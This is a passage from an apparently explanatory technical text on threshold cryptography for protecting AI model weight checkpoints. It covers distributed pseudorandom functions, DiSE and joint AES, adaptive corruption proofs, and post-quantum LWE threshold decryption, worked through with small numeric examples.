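Using different programs reduces both risks, but not equally. One unpredictable contribution is enough to make the sum unpredictable, even if the other four random number generators are faulty. But at least three of the five machines must stay secure, because an intruder on any three can reconstruct the key. The custodians should generate their contributions on the devices where they will keep their shares, since moving a share from a laptop to a safer device may leave a copy on the laptop.

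The protocol also cannot verify that its five participants are independent. Every check passes even if one administrator manages three of the machines, or if an intruder adds three false names to the list of participants before the protocol starts. The custodians should therefore confirm one another's identities and signing keys in person before creating the key.

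## Threshold symmetric encryption and key wrapping

Custodians who share a symmetric wrapping key can use it without reassembling it. In threshold symmetric encryption, any three of the five custodians can jointly encrypt or decrypt, but fewer than three cannot. Encryption requires three custodians because the key has no public half. The custodians could run AES jointly on their shares, but most schemes instead use a function that is easier to compute from shares.

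### Distributed pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function turns a secret key and an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same output. AES can be used as a pseudorandom function for 16-byte inputs, and a keyed hash can be used for longer ones.

*Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs* (Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, 1999) divides a pseudorandom function among several servers, here the custodians. A requester sends the input to any three custodians and combines their answers. Every group of three produces the same output, and the custodians don't have to communicate with one another.

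One version uses only ordinary ciphers and works like Shamir's padlocks. There are ten random keys, each named here after the two custodians who don't have it:

| Custodian | Keys held |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23, 24, 25, 34, 35, 45 |
| 2 | 13, 14, 15, 34, 35, 45 |
| 3 | 12, 14, 15, 24, 25, 45 |
| 4 | 12, 13, 15, 23, 25, 35 |
| 5 | 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34 |

Each custodian applies the cipher to the input under each of their six keys and returns the six results. The requester XORs the ten different results to get the output. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 together have all ten keys, but custodians 1 and 2 alone lack key 12. They can XOR their nine results, but the output also depends on the result under key 12, which they cannot predict without breaking the cipher.

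When only three custodians answer, some results come from just one of them, and the requester cannot check those results. When all five answer, each result arrives three times, so a single liar is outvoted. Two liars can still win a vote, as custodians 4 and 5 could against custodian 3 on key 12. If the output unlocks a data key, the requester can again use the checkpoint's GCM tags to tell which group of three answered correctly.

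The custodians can set this up without a dealer. For each key, one of its three holders generates it at random and sends it to the other two, and all three compare hashes to check that they have the same key. Two dishonest custodians will together know nine of the ten keys, but not the one that the three honest custodians created among themselves.

Replacing the keys is harder. With Shamir's scheme, custodians can change their shares without changing the secret by adding shares of zero, but Naor and colleagues knew of no equivalent for this version. If a thief may have copied one custodian's keys, the custodians must generate new ones. This changes every output, so they must also wrap every data key again.

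The number of keys also grows quickly. With n holders and a threshold of t, each holder needs one key for every group of t − 1 other holders. For 50 holders and a threshold of four, that is 18,424 keys each (Naor and colleagues print 4,606, which doesn't match their formula). For 40 holders and a threshold of 20, it is 69 billion. *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions*, by Micali and Sidney, had earlier proposed a similar way to share a function for key escrow. It also proved a lower bound on the number of keys, which Naor and colleagues' version meets exactly.

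### The version based on discrete logarithms

For large groups of holders, Naor and colleagues offer a version in which each holder stores one number and performs one exponentiation per request. The function raises the input to a secret exponent, and each holder has a Shamir share of that exponent.

Suppose the group is the powers of 2 modulo 23, the secret is 7, the custodians hold the usual shares and the input is 3. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 return 3⁴ = 12, 3⁷ = 2 and 3⁵ = 13. The requester uses the Lagrange coefficients as exponents and gets 12³ × 2⁻³ × 13¹ = 2, which equals 3⁷. This is the same calculation as in threshold ElGamal, so the custodians can prove their answers correct in the same way. They can also replace their shares without changing the function.

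The requester must not be able to choose the number that the custodians raise to a power. Someone who has the outputs for 16 and 3, which are 18 and 2, can multiply them to get 36, which is 13 modulo 23. This is the output for 2, because 16 × 3 is 48, which is 2 modulo 23, but no custodian approved a request for that output. The custodians therefore hash each input into the group before raising it to a power. The security proof treats this hash as a random function and assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, so a quantum computer would break this version.

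Naor and colleagues also describe a version that needs no hardness assumption but protects only a limited number of outputs. The dealer draws a random polynomial P(x, y) and gives custodian i the polynomial P(i, y). The output for an input h is P(0, h), which three custodians can interpolate. To protect 2,160 checkpoints, each custodian must store 2,160 numbers, or 69 kB. Separate shares of every data key would take the same space, but here the dealer can distribute everything before any checkpoint exists.

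### DiSE

A shared function doesn't yet amount to a secure encryption scheme. If the cluster used the output for a checkpoint's name as an encryption key, anyone who obtained that output could encrypt other messages under the same name. Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues (2018), in *DiSE*, tied each output to a single message. To wrap a data key with their method, the training cluster does the following:

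1. It hashes the data key with a fresh random value to get a commitment.
2. It sends the commitment to three custodians, who check that the request comes from the cluster.
3. Each custodian evaluates their part of the function on the cluster's name and the commitment, and returns the result.
4. The cluster combines the three results and expands the output into a mask.
5. It XORs the mask with the data key and the random value, then stores the result with its name and the commitment.

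To unwrap the data key, a machine sends the stored name and commitment to any three custodians. If they approve, it combines their answers, removes the mask and hashes the recovered data key with the random value. It accepts the data key only if the hash matches the commitment. The custodians never see the data key.

The method also limits who can create valid ciphertexts. Each commitment is valid for only one message, so the cluster cannot use one approval to create several ciphertexts. With a public wrapping key, by contrast, anyone can encrypt their own data key, and the developer needs a signature to tell it from a genuine one.

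The custodians perform the same calculation for wrapping and unwrapping, so an intruder who controls the training cluster could resubmit an old commitment as if it were new and recover a data key that the cluster had already erased. Honest clusters never repeat a commitment when wrapping, so the custodians can record each commitment and reject any wrapping request that repeats one. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one custodian, who will recognise the repeat. If that custodian is dishonest, the attack can still succeed, so the custodians should also share their records with each other.

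In a 2019 talk, Agrawal and colleagues reported that the fastest version of DiSE, which uses only symmetric cryptography, could perform up to a million encryptions or decryptions a second, or alternatively respond in under a millisecond with up to 18 parties. Versions that protect against false answers are much slower. *HiSE* (Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) puts them at no more than a few hundred operations a second, even on a local network. These measurements are old, but either speed is ample for a cluster that wraps one data key an hour.

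### Later versions of DiSE

*Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later scheme, DiAE, exposed flaws in DiSE's proposed implementations. Because of these flaws, a machine might get neither the original message nor an error when some holders lied. Another scheme, ParaDiSE, replaced DiSE's separate definitions of secrecy and integrity with a stronger combined one.

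Le Mouël and colleagues removed the dealer from the discrete-logarithm version by having the holders generate the key jointly. This made setup moderately slower but did not affect encryption or decryption. If someone cheats, the protocol stops rather than continuing without the cheater, because an excluded party would have no assurance that the key was random.

*Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Mukherjee, 2020) extended the security proof to attackers who choose which parties to corrupt while the protocol is running. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) kept that protection and based its security on a lattice problem that should also resist quantum computers. Its work per encryption grows only in proportion to the number of parties, and its prototype handled more operations per second than any earlier version of DiSE. For five custodians, the version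 with ten cipher keys is simpler and already avoids discrete logarithms.

*Amortized Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Christodorescu, Gaddam and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets a client encrypt a large batch of messages after one exchange with the holders, but requires a separate exchange to decrypt each message. A cluster could use this to wrap a week's 168 data keys at once, while the custodians still approved the opening of each checkpoint individually. However, the cluster would have to generate the data keys in advance, so an intruder could copy a week's worth of them.

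Dey and colleagues sped up decryption by arranging the messages as the leaves of a binary tree. One exchange opens a whole branch, so opening any run of consecutive messages takes at most a logarithmic number of exchanges. With the checkpoint's 1,863 chunks as the messages, custodians could release any run of consecutive chunks in at most 20 exchanges without opening the rest, but running the model requires all the chunks. In tests, the scheme decrypted over 6,000 records a second, 10 to 65 times the throughput of the 2021 method. It encrypted about 3,000 a second, roughly 4.5 times slower than that method, and added about 500 bytes to each record. It also relies on elliptic-curve assumptions.

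### Computing AES jointly

Custodians can also compute AES itself on shares of its key. This produces an ordinary AES ciphertext, which existing equipment with the same key can decrypt. Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes includes AES, the lighter cipher Ascon, hash functions and message authentication codes. Of the previews NIST lists, Maestro and MiniMPC cover AES, and Threshcon covers Ascon.

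Most steps of AES are linear, so each party can carry them out on its own shares. The exception is the S-box, a table that replaces each byte with another. *Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026) describes Maestro, in which three parties look up an entry in this table without learning its position.

Suppose a table contains 5, 9, 4 and 7 at positions 0 to 3, and the parties have shares of the secret position 2:

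1. In advance, they create shares of a random position, say 3, and of a list with a 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere: (0, 0, 0, 1).
2. They reveal only 2 XOR 3, which is 1. Because the 3 is random, this gives away nothing about the 2.
3. Each party rearranges its shares of the list by XORing every position with 1. The hidden list is now (0, 0, 1, 0).
4. Each party multiplies its shares of the list by the public table entries and adds them up. The results are shares of 4, the entry at position 2.

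Maestro divides each value into three parts and gives each party two of them, so any two parties together can reconstruct the value. It therefore protects against one corrupt party out of three. The five custodians would need a different protocol for their 3-of-5 rule. If a party drops out or cheats, the others stop without a result.

*MiniMPC* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects against more corrupt parties, up to all but one. Any three custodians could multiply their shares by their Lagrange coefficients to get additive shares of the key, then run the protocol among themselves even if two were dishonest.

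MiniMPC uses garbled circuits, in which one party, the garbler, encrypts the truth table of each logic gate, and another, the evaluator, can decrypt only the row that matches the secret inputs. In simpler designs, a dishonest garbler can corrupt one row and see whether the calculation fails, which reveals whether the evaluator used that row. According to Wang's project slides (2026), MiniMPC prevents this by splitting the table and hiding the order of its rows from the garbler. Each shared bit also has a tag, and a party cannot forge a matching tag for a false bit without knowing another party's secret.

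In January 2026, Wang reported that the implementation was 40% complete and the benchmarks 0%, so only Maestro had measured speeds. In Maestro, Morita and colleagues used three servers on a fast local network to encrypt 100,000 AES blocks in 2.34 seconds, or 42,799 blocks a second, with about 40 MB of communication.

### Why the custodians wrap only the data key

At Maestro's measured speed, jointly encrypting the checkpoint's 125 billion AES blocks would take about 34 days and 50 TB of communication, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary AES on one processor thread. To keep up with a cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour, the developer would need more than 800 such groups of servers. The measurements appear to be for AES-128. AES-256 would probably take about 40% longer because it has 14 rounds instead of ten.

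Wrapping a 32-byte data key with AES-GCM takes only four AES evaluations, but all the parties have to be online together. Maestro's mode with the highest overall speed needs 30 rounds of messages, or about three seconds if each round takes a tenth of a second. Another mode needs ten rounds after the parties do some work in advance.

The practical arrangement is therefore for one machine to encrypt the file and for the custodians to wrap its data key jointly. Naor and colleagues described this in 1999 for files that must stay secret for many years:

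1. A machine encrypts the file under a random data key and hashes the ciphertext.
2. It asks the custodians for the shared function's output on that hash and a policy that states who may decrypt the file.
3. It XORs the output with the data key, and stores the result with the file and the policy.

To open the file, a machine hashes the stored ciphertext and makes the same request. The custodians don't store anything for each file. If someone adds their own name to the policy, the function returns a different output, which doesn't unwrap the data key. Naor and colleagues also recommend using part of the output as an authentication key to detect changes to the file or the wrapped data key.

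Dey and colleagues object to encrypting a large dataset under one wrapped key, because any program that needs a single record then receives the key to all of them. This objection matters less for a checkpoint, since running the model requires every weight. The machine running the model still holds the data key while it works, regardless of how the custodians wrapped it.

### Symmetric or public-key wrapping

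The choice depends mainly on how often the developer needs to encrypt:

| | TDH2 | Shared function with ten cipher keys | Shared function with discrete logarithms | Joint AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians needed to wrap | None | Three | Three | A quorum, online together |
| Secrets stored by each custodian | 32 bytes | 192 bytes | 32 bytes | Shares of one AES key |
| Messages between custodians | None | None | None | Several rounds |
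| Public-key assumption for wrapping | Yes | No | Yes | Not in Maestro; possibly in MiniMPC |

MiniMPC's entry is uncertain because it starts from a small number of oblivious transfers, which the parties can base on either Diffie–Hellman or a lattice problem. In an oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which.

For the 90-day training run, symmetric wrapping would require 6,480 responses from custodians. People could not approve a request every hour, so the developer would have to automate at least three custodians' machines and keep them online. An intruder who took over all three could also unwrap every data key. TDH2 is the better choice during training because it lets the custodians' shares stay offline.

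Symmetric wrapping better suits a finished model that the developer encrypts once and keeps for decades. The developer should encrypt the model again under a new data key before archiving it, in case someone has copied the old public-key ciphertext.

Even the version with ten cipher keys may depend on public-key cryptography to protect its messages. As with Shamir shares, an eavesdropper could record messages sent over ordinary internet connections and decrypt them once someone breaks that cryptography. The eavesdropper would learn one checkpoint's data key from three custodians' answers, but every data key from the original delivery of the function keys.

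Naor and colleagues note that the private channels can use symmetric encryption instead, and Maestro's connections can also start from secrets the parties already share. The custodians can exchange channel keys in person when they create the ten function keys. Someone will have to deliver channel keys by hand to any new machine that opens the archive years later.

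## Share holders corrupted before or during the protocol

Security proofs for threshold schemes assume a limit on how many custodians an attacker can control, and many also assume a limit on when the attacker can choose them. A static attacker chooses which custodians to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive attacker can choose each one at any time, based on everything seen so far. With a 3-of-5 threshold, either kind of attacker can corrupt up to two custodians. Corrupting a custodian gives the attacker everything on that custodian's device, including the share, stored messages and any random numbers still in memory.

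Custodians corrupted by a passive attacker follow the protocol and only pass on what they see, while those corrupted by an active attacker can also send false data or nothing. Either kind of attacker can be static, choosing whom to corrupt in advance, or adaptive, choosing as the attack proceeds. For example, a thief who opens one safe and then decides which to open next is passive and adaptive, while a saboteur who joined the group before it created the key is active and static. To protect against attackers who move between custodians over the years, the custodians must renew their shares.

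For model weights, an adaptive attacker is the realistic assumption. An archive's key may stay in use for years, and an intruder on the company's mail server can see which custodians answer requests and from which devices before deciding whom to bribe or hack. In *Adaptive Security for Threshold Cryptosystems*, Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues (1999) also considered the adaptive attacker model closer to real threats, but noted that most published work assumed static attackers because the proofs are easier.

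Some corruption fits neither model. A buyer could publicly offer money for partial decryptions, and a custodian who is about to leave might accept. The buyer did not choose this custodian and did not know about the planned departure. *Threshold Encryption with Internally Motivated Corruptions* (Bormet, Othman and Wagner, 2026) describes a practical attack of this kind on a scheme with a standard security proof. It also shows that some forms of this corruption defeat every threshold encryption scheme, and it presents schemes that withstand other forms.

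A protocol that is secure against static attackers can still fail against adaptive ones. Brandão and Peralta describe the classic example, in which a protocol gives the key to a small group that is hard to guess and later announces its members. Suppose 100 share holders are supposed to withstand 50 corruptions, but the protocol gives the key to a random 50 of them. A static attacker has about one chance in 10^29 of picking the right 50, while an adaptive attacker can wait for the announcement and then corrupt those 50. If the protocol gave the key to a random two of five custodians, even a static attacker would succeed one time in ten.

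### Stealing Shamir shares one at a time

If a trusted dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme and publishes nothing about the shares, a thief gains no advantage by choosing victims adaptively. The thief might steal custodian 1's share first, then custodian 2's if the first share is even or custodian 5's if it is odd. In the example modulo 11, the first share is 4, so the thief takes custodian 2's share, which is 7.

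A thief who steals one share learns nothing about the secret, so the choice of the second custodian to steal from cannot depend on the secret. The thief therefore learns no more from the two shares than if he had chosen both custodians in advance. The same reasoning applies to any rule for choosing custodians and to up to t − 1 thefts, so perfect secrecy still holds.

Encrypted delivery complicates this because an eavesdropper who recorded the dealer's messages has ciphertexts that normally determine the shares inside them. These ciphertexts make security proofs difficult in the same way that published commitments do.

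### How published values trap a proof

Most proofs for threshold decryption use a simulation. Suppose a program could control two custodians and break threshold ElGamal. The proof builds a second program, the simulator, that uses the attacking program to solve a problem cryptographers consider hard. The simulator receives a public key without the private key. It must imitate the honest custodians by producing messages that the attacking program cannot distinguish from real ones.

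Against a static attacker who names custodians 1 and 2 at the start, the simulator can do the following:

1. It draws two random shares, say 4 and 7, and gives them to the attacker.
2. Interpolation shows that custodian 3's share must be s − 3 × 4 + 3 × 7, or s + 9, where s is the unknown private key.
3. It computes custodian 3's public verification key as 13 × 2⁹ = 13 × 6 = 78, which is 9 modulo 23.

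This is the correct value, 2⁵, although the simulator never learns the exponent 5. The attacker may not request the exponent because custodian 3 stays honest.

An adaptive attacker can look at all five verification keys (16, 13, 9, 6 and 3) before breaking into custodian 3. The simulator must then produce custodian 3's share, which is the power of 2 that gives 9, and finding it means solving a discrete logarithm. The simulator cannot avoid this by choosing every share itself, because any three shares would give it the private key. It could then solve the hard problem without the attacker's help, so the proof would not show that the scheme is secure.

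Keeping the verification keys secret would not remove the problem. Jarecki and Lysyanskaya (2000), in *Adaptively Secure Threshold Cryptography*, point out that partial results, such as 16 raised to each share, also determine the shares. The problem shows only that this proof fails, and the scheme may still be secure.

### Guessing the victims

With few custodians, a security proof for static attackers can be extended to adaptive ones. The simulator guesses at the start which two custodians the attacker will corrupt, and aborts if the guess is wrong. Five custodians form ten pairs, so the guess is right one time in ten. If an adaptive attacker could break the scheme with some advantage over chance, a static attacker who guessed the pair would have at least a tenth of that advantage. The extension therefore loses log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of security.

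The loss grows quickly with the size of the group. The last column assumes that the static proof gives 128 bits:

| Corrupted holders | Possible groups | Bits lost | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 124.7 |
| 4 of 9 | 126 | 7.0 | 121.0 |
| 9 of 19 | 92,378 | 16.5 | 111.5 |
| 24 of 49 | 6.3 × 10^13 | 45.8 | 82.2 |
| 50 of 100 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 96.3 | 31.7 |

An ordinary computer can perform 2^32 simple steps in seconds, so the proof guarantees almost no security for 100 holders. The loss for five holders is 3.3 bits, which hardly matters and which a slightly larger elliptic curve would more than recover. TDH2's original proof assumes a static attacker, but this argument extends it to adaptive attackers.

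The argument works for a contest that the attacker either wins or loses, such as learning something about a data key, but it does not cover every definition of security. *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues) gives a counterexample with three parties, in which a dealer sends one bit to custodian 1 and then another to custodian 2. The attacker corrupts custodian 1, reads the first bit, and takes over the dealer only if that bit is 1, changing the second bit to 0. A static attacker must decide whether to corrupt the dealer before seeing the first bit.

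The protocol is perfectly secure against static attackers under a definition that compares it with a trusted party delivering both bits. It fails against the adaptive attacker because a simulator receives the first bit only after the trusted party has delivered both, when it is too late to change the second. For passive attackers, the same work proves that static and adaptive security are equivalent when the group is small, and for groups of any size if the attacker has unlimited computing power and the protocol's secrecy is perfect.

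### Erasing data, or doing without

Larger groups need protocols that avoid this problem. In a 1999 protocol by Canetti and colleagues, each party erases a secret number before publishing the value computed from it. An attacker who breaks in later doesn't find the number, so the simulator doesn't have to produce it. The method works only for numbers the party no longer needs.

They used additive shares for numbers that a party still needs. In the earlier example, the additive shares of 7 are 3, 10, 6, 1 and 9. The simulator chooses the first four and computes the fifth public value from the public key, as 13 ÷ 2²⁰ = 6 modulo 23, without using the share 9. It can therefore reveal every custodian's share except the fifth, whereas with Shamir shares it can have at most two of the five.

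The simulator picks the exceptional custodian at random. If the attacker corrupts that custodian, which happens at most 40% of the time with two corruptions out of five, the simulator rewinds the attacking program and tries again with different random choices. Each rewind has to stay within one run of the protocol, because the attacking program might make different requests if the simulator went back past earlier ones. The simulator would then have used outside help on requests that are no longer in the attacking program's history, and a success on one of those would prove nothing.

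Canetti and colleagues describe the method's extra overhead as small, but Libert and Yung note in *Adaptively Secure Non-Interactive Threshold Cryptosystems* that, for RSA signatures, it requires all servers to refresh their shares after every use of the key. A t-of-n scheme then effectively needs all n share holders, which would be a serious drawback for custodians who keep their shares offline.

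Erasure of secret data is hard to guarantee, because copies can survive in swap files and backups. Jarecki and Lysyanskaya removed the need for it by having the simulator choose one holder, fixed for the whole proof, whose internal state it cannot simulate. The simulation fails if the attacker corrupts that holder, which happens less than half the time when a minority of holders are corrupt. The proof therefore loses a factor of at most two, even for 100 holders, compared with about 10^29 for guessing the full set of corrupted holders.

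Their protocols use additive shares throughout, and encrypt messages in a way that lets the simulator decide later what a ciphertext contained. As a result, each decryption takes several rounds of messages between the holders. They also made it safe to run many decryptions at once, in a separate construction that does use erasure. Each holder commits to a proof that its answer is correct, erases the secret and only then reveals the answer, so the simulator never has to rewind.

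### Adaptively secure decryption in one message

Libert and Yung built the first threshold decryption scheme that combines adaptive security, protection against disguised ciphertexts, short shares and a single message from each holder. Part of each share is random and has no effect on its verification key, which lets the simulator produce a convincing share for any holder the attacker corrupts. The scheme needs a group whose size is the product of three secret primes, so its numbers must be about as long as an RSA modulus. If someone discovered the primes, the proof of adaptive security would fail, though the proof against static attackers would still hold.

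Newer schemes work in ordinary elliptic-curve groups. Das, Ren and Yang, in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, give each custodian an extra Shamir share of the number 0. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 3, 8 and 4 of zero, and a hash of the ciphertext gives 8. Each custodian multiplies their usual partial decryption by 8 raised to the extra share:

- Custodian 1: 9 × 8³ = 8
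- Custodian 2: 18 × 8⁸ = 3
- Custodian 3: 6 × 8⁴ = 12

The usual Lagrange coefficients give 8³ × 3⁻³ × 12¹ = 18 modulo 23, the same mask as before, because the extra factors cancel.

In the proof, the simulator replaces the shared zero with another number. Two custodians cannot notice the change, since two Shamir shares reveal nothing about the shared number. The simulator can then place the hard problem in a second public base and choose every share itself, so it can reveal any custodian's share. The partial decryptions would no longer combine correctly, but the simulator corrects for this by choosing the hash outputs, which the proof treats as random.

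The version that also rejects disguised ciphertexts uses two extra shares of zero, so each custodian stores 96 bytes instead of 32. Das and colleagues compared it with their version of TDH2, using a threshold parameter of 64. A partial decryption took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 1.9, combining the answers took 182 milliseconds instead of 107, and each answer was 288 bytes instead of 224. These differences are trivial for five custodians who open an archive twice a year.

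*Back to the future* (Shoup, 2025) makes a similarly small change to TDH2 and proves the result, TDH2a, secure against adaptive attackers under the same assumptions as the original. A second variant, TDH2abc, can replace TDH2 in a running system without changing the public key, so the custodians could still open old checkpoints. A developer starting a new archive has little reason to choose the original TDH2.

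### A possible attack on threshold Schnorr signatures

Threshold Schnorr signatures are widely used, and their missing proof of adaptive security may reflect a real weakness. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes an attack that works if a certain search problem is easy. The attack applies to schemes that publish a verification key for each Shamir share, including FROST, which is already in use.

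A Schnorr signature consists of two numbers, R and z. To check it, anyone hashes the public key, the message and R to get a challenge c, then confirms that 2^z = R × 13^c modulo 23. The attacker forges a signature like this:

1. The attacker builds R from the verification keys, for example by raising custodian 3's key to the fifth power, which gives 9⁵ = 8.
2. The attacker hashes R with the message to get the challenge, say 6.
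3. The private key equals three times share 1, minus three times share 2, plus share 3. Multiplying it by 6 contributes share 3 six times, and R contributes it five times more. Eleven times any number is zero modulo 11, so share 3 drops out.
4. The attacker corrupts custodians 1 and 2 and computes z = 18 × 4 − 18 × 7 = −54, which is 1 modulo 11.

The signature is valid, since 8 × 13⁶ = 2 = 2¹. If the challenge had been 8, the attacker would have corrupted custodians 1 and 4 instead. Seven of the eleven possible challenges let some pair forge a signature, but a static attacker must choose the pair before seeing the challenge.

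In a group of realistic size, each pair fits only one challenge for a given R. Five custodians form ten pairs, so at most ten of roughly 2^256 challenges help, which makes the attack infeasible. With several hundred holders, a suitable set of victims may well exist, but it isn't known whether anyone can find it efficiently. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) reports that this search is equivalent to a problem in coding theory. Many related problems are provably hard in the worst case, but those results don't quite cover the values used here.

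Crites and Stewart showed that any proof of full adaptive security for these schemes must assume that some cases of the search are hard. In *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*, Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025) proved FROST secure against half the usual number of corruptions under its original assumptions, and against the full number with a new assumption about a related search problem. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2025) then modified FROST to remove the need for the new assumption.

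The attack doesn't apply to threshold decryption, because it depends on the equation for checking a Schnorr signature. It would matter to a developer only if a large group used such signatures to approve checkpoints or decryption requests.

### What NIST requires

In NIST's call for threshold schemes, Brandão and Peralta require submitters to prove security against active attackers. The proof may assume that these attackers are static, meaning they choose which holders to corrupt before the protocol starts. For adaptive attackers, who can choose during the protocol, submitters must provide at least a "best-effort technical discussion", although NIST strongly prefers a proof. Submitters must also discuss how holders could recover from corruption, for example by renewing their shares.

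Brandao (2025) explained in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* that the rule about adaptive attackers is meant to exclude schemes that would leak the key under adaptive corruption despite a valid proof of security against static corruption. The requirements cover critical properties such as the secrecy of the key. A scheme may let a cheater stop the protocol if its designers don't consider availability critical, so a developer who needs the archive to open in an emergency needs to check separately whether a cheater could prevent it.

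The minimum strength of about 128 bits also applies only to the static case. NIST encourages submitters to state which parameters would give 128 bits against adaptive attackers. By the guessing argument, a scheme with five share holders and a static proof of secrecy reaches that level if its parameters give at least 3.3 bits more than 128 against static attackers.

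## Post-quantum threshold decryption

With five custodians, adaptive corruption reduces security by 3.3 bits, which slightly larger parameters make up for. No practical parameters protect ElGamal, RSA or Paillier from an attacker with a large quantum computer, who can compute the private key from the public key without corrupting any custodian.

### Why a thief can wait

Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could factor integers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently (Recht, 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*). Both problems contain a repeating pattern. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 15 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 1, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 3,072-bit modulus, the period is far too long to find by computing one power after another. A quantum computer can compute the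 powers for a superposition of all exponents, then apply a quantum Fourier transform to find the period. An attacker can use the factors to compute the private key for RSA or Paillier.

In an ElGamal example with public key 13, the value of 2^x × 13^y modulo 23 stays the same whenever y rises by 1 and x falls by 7, because 13 equals 2⁷ modulo 23. Finding that repeat reveals the private key, 7.

Recht doubts that such a machine will ever exist, and notes that engineers have not used a quantum computer to factor any number larger than 15. Others expect one soon. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, the company Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 qubits (quantum bits) would be enough to break P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Cloudflare reports that Google has drastically improved the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography,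 but has published only a zero-knowledge proof that it has the improved algorithm.

The developer has to act before knowing who is right, because a thief can copy the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key today and decrypt them later. The risk depends on how long the weights must stay secret. Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, but most people don't need to. A checkpoint's commercial value may fade within a few years, but a model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous for longer.

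In the running case, Shamir shares have perfect secrecy, so two of them reveal nothing, even to an attacker with a quantum computer. AES-256 also appears safe. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search, needs about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key, and most of them have to run one after another. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on a version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. The attack needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key. Full AES-128 remains unbroken, and AES-256 has 14 rounds. The weak point is therefore the public-key step that wraps the data key.

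### Learning with errors

Most post-quantum encryption relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which is to solve a system of linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong. Suppose the private key is the pair (7, 5), with arithmetic modulo 97. The public key is a list of equations:

| Row | Multipliers | Exact result | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20 | 73 | +1 | 74 |
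| 2 | 33, 4 | 57 | −1 | 56 |
| 3 | 50, 62 | 78 | +1 | 79 |

The exact result in row 1 is 10 × 7 + 20 × 5 = 170, which is 73 modulo 97. Without the errors, any two rows would be enough to calculate the key. With errors and a key of about a thousand numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to recover it, even with a quantum computer.

To encrypt one bit, the training cluster adds up a random selection of rows. Adding rows 1 and 3 gives the multipliers 60 and 82 and the result 153, which is 56 modulo 97. If the bit is 1, the cluster also adds 48, about half the modulus, and gets 7, so the ciphertext is (60, 82, 7). If the bit is 0, it leaves the result at 56.

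The owner of the private key multiplies the first two numbers by the corresponding numbers in the key and adds the products. The result, called the inner product, is 60 × 7 + 82 × 5 = 830, which is 54 modulo 97. Subtracting 54 from 7 gives −47, which is 50 modulo 97. Since 50 is close to 48 and far from 0, the bit is 1. The remaining 2 is the sum of the errors, and rounding removes it.

### The leak in an exact answer

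The inner product is linear, so custodians can compute it on Shamir shares. The dealer shares the 7 with the polynomial 7 + 5x + 3x² and the 5 with 5 + 2x + x², both modulo 97. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold (15, 8), (29, 13) and (49, 20), and their inner products with (60, 82) are 4, 90 and 21. The Lagrange coefficients 3, −3 and 1 combine these into 3 × 4 − 3 × 90 + 21 = −237, which is again 54 modulo 97.

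Rounding is not linear, so the custodians cannot split it among themselves. The combiner has to do it, so it sees the exact value, 54, which gives it an equation for the key with no error. If the custodians also decrypt a ciphertext made from rows 1 and 2, the combiner gets a second exact equation, in which 43 times the first number plus 24 times the second equals 33. The only solution to both equations is the key, 7 and 5.

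A private key at the highest security level of ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard, consists of 1,024 numbers. Each ciphertext would provide 256 equations in those numbers, so four approved requests could expose the whole key. In threshold ElGamal, the custodians can answer any number of requests, because recovering a share from an answer requires solving a discrete logarithm.

To prevent this, each custodian adds random noise to their answer. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 add 1, −1 and 1, so they send 5, 89 and 22. The combined value is 61 instead of 54, and subtracting it from 7 leaves 43, which still rounds to 48. But the Lagrange coefficients multiply the three errors of size 1, which add up to an error of 7.

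Other groups produce much larger shifts. Custodians 2, 4 and 5 have the coefficients 10/3, −5 and 8/3, which are −29, −5 and 35 modulo 97. If custodian 5 adds 1 and the others add nothing, the result shifts by 35 and the combiner reads a 0 instead of a 1.

### The price of extra noise

In 2018, Boneh, Gennaro and colleagues proposed two ways to control this growth. One scales the noise by (n!)², which cancels the denominators of the coefficients. That adds about 14 bits to the modulus for five custodians, but more than 1,000 bits for a hundred. The other replaces Shamir's scheme with one whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, such as the padlock method for five custodians. The combiner adds one answer for each of the ten parts, so the total noise is only the sum of the noise in those answers.

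The noise must also be large enough to hide the errors in the ciphertext. If a custodian's noise is a thousand times larger than an error, an observer has about one chance in a thousand of detecting the error's effect. Reducing that chance to 2^−80 requires noise 2^80 times larger than the error, so the modulus must grow by 80 bits to leave room for rounding. ML-KEM's modulus has 12 bits, so a comparable threshold scheme would need about 92.

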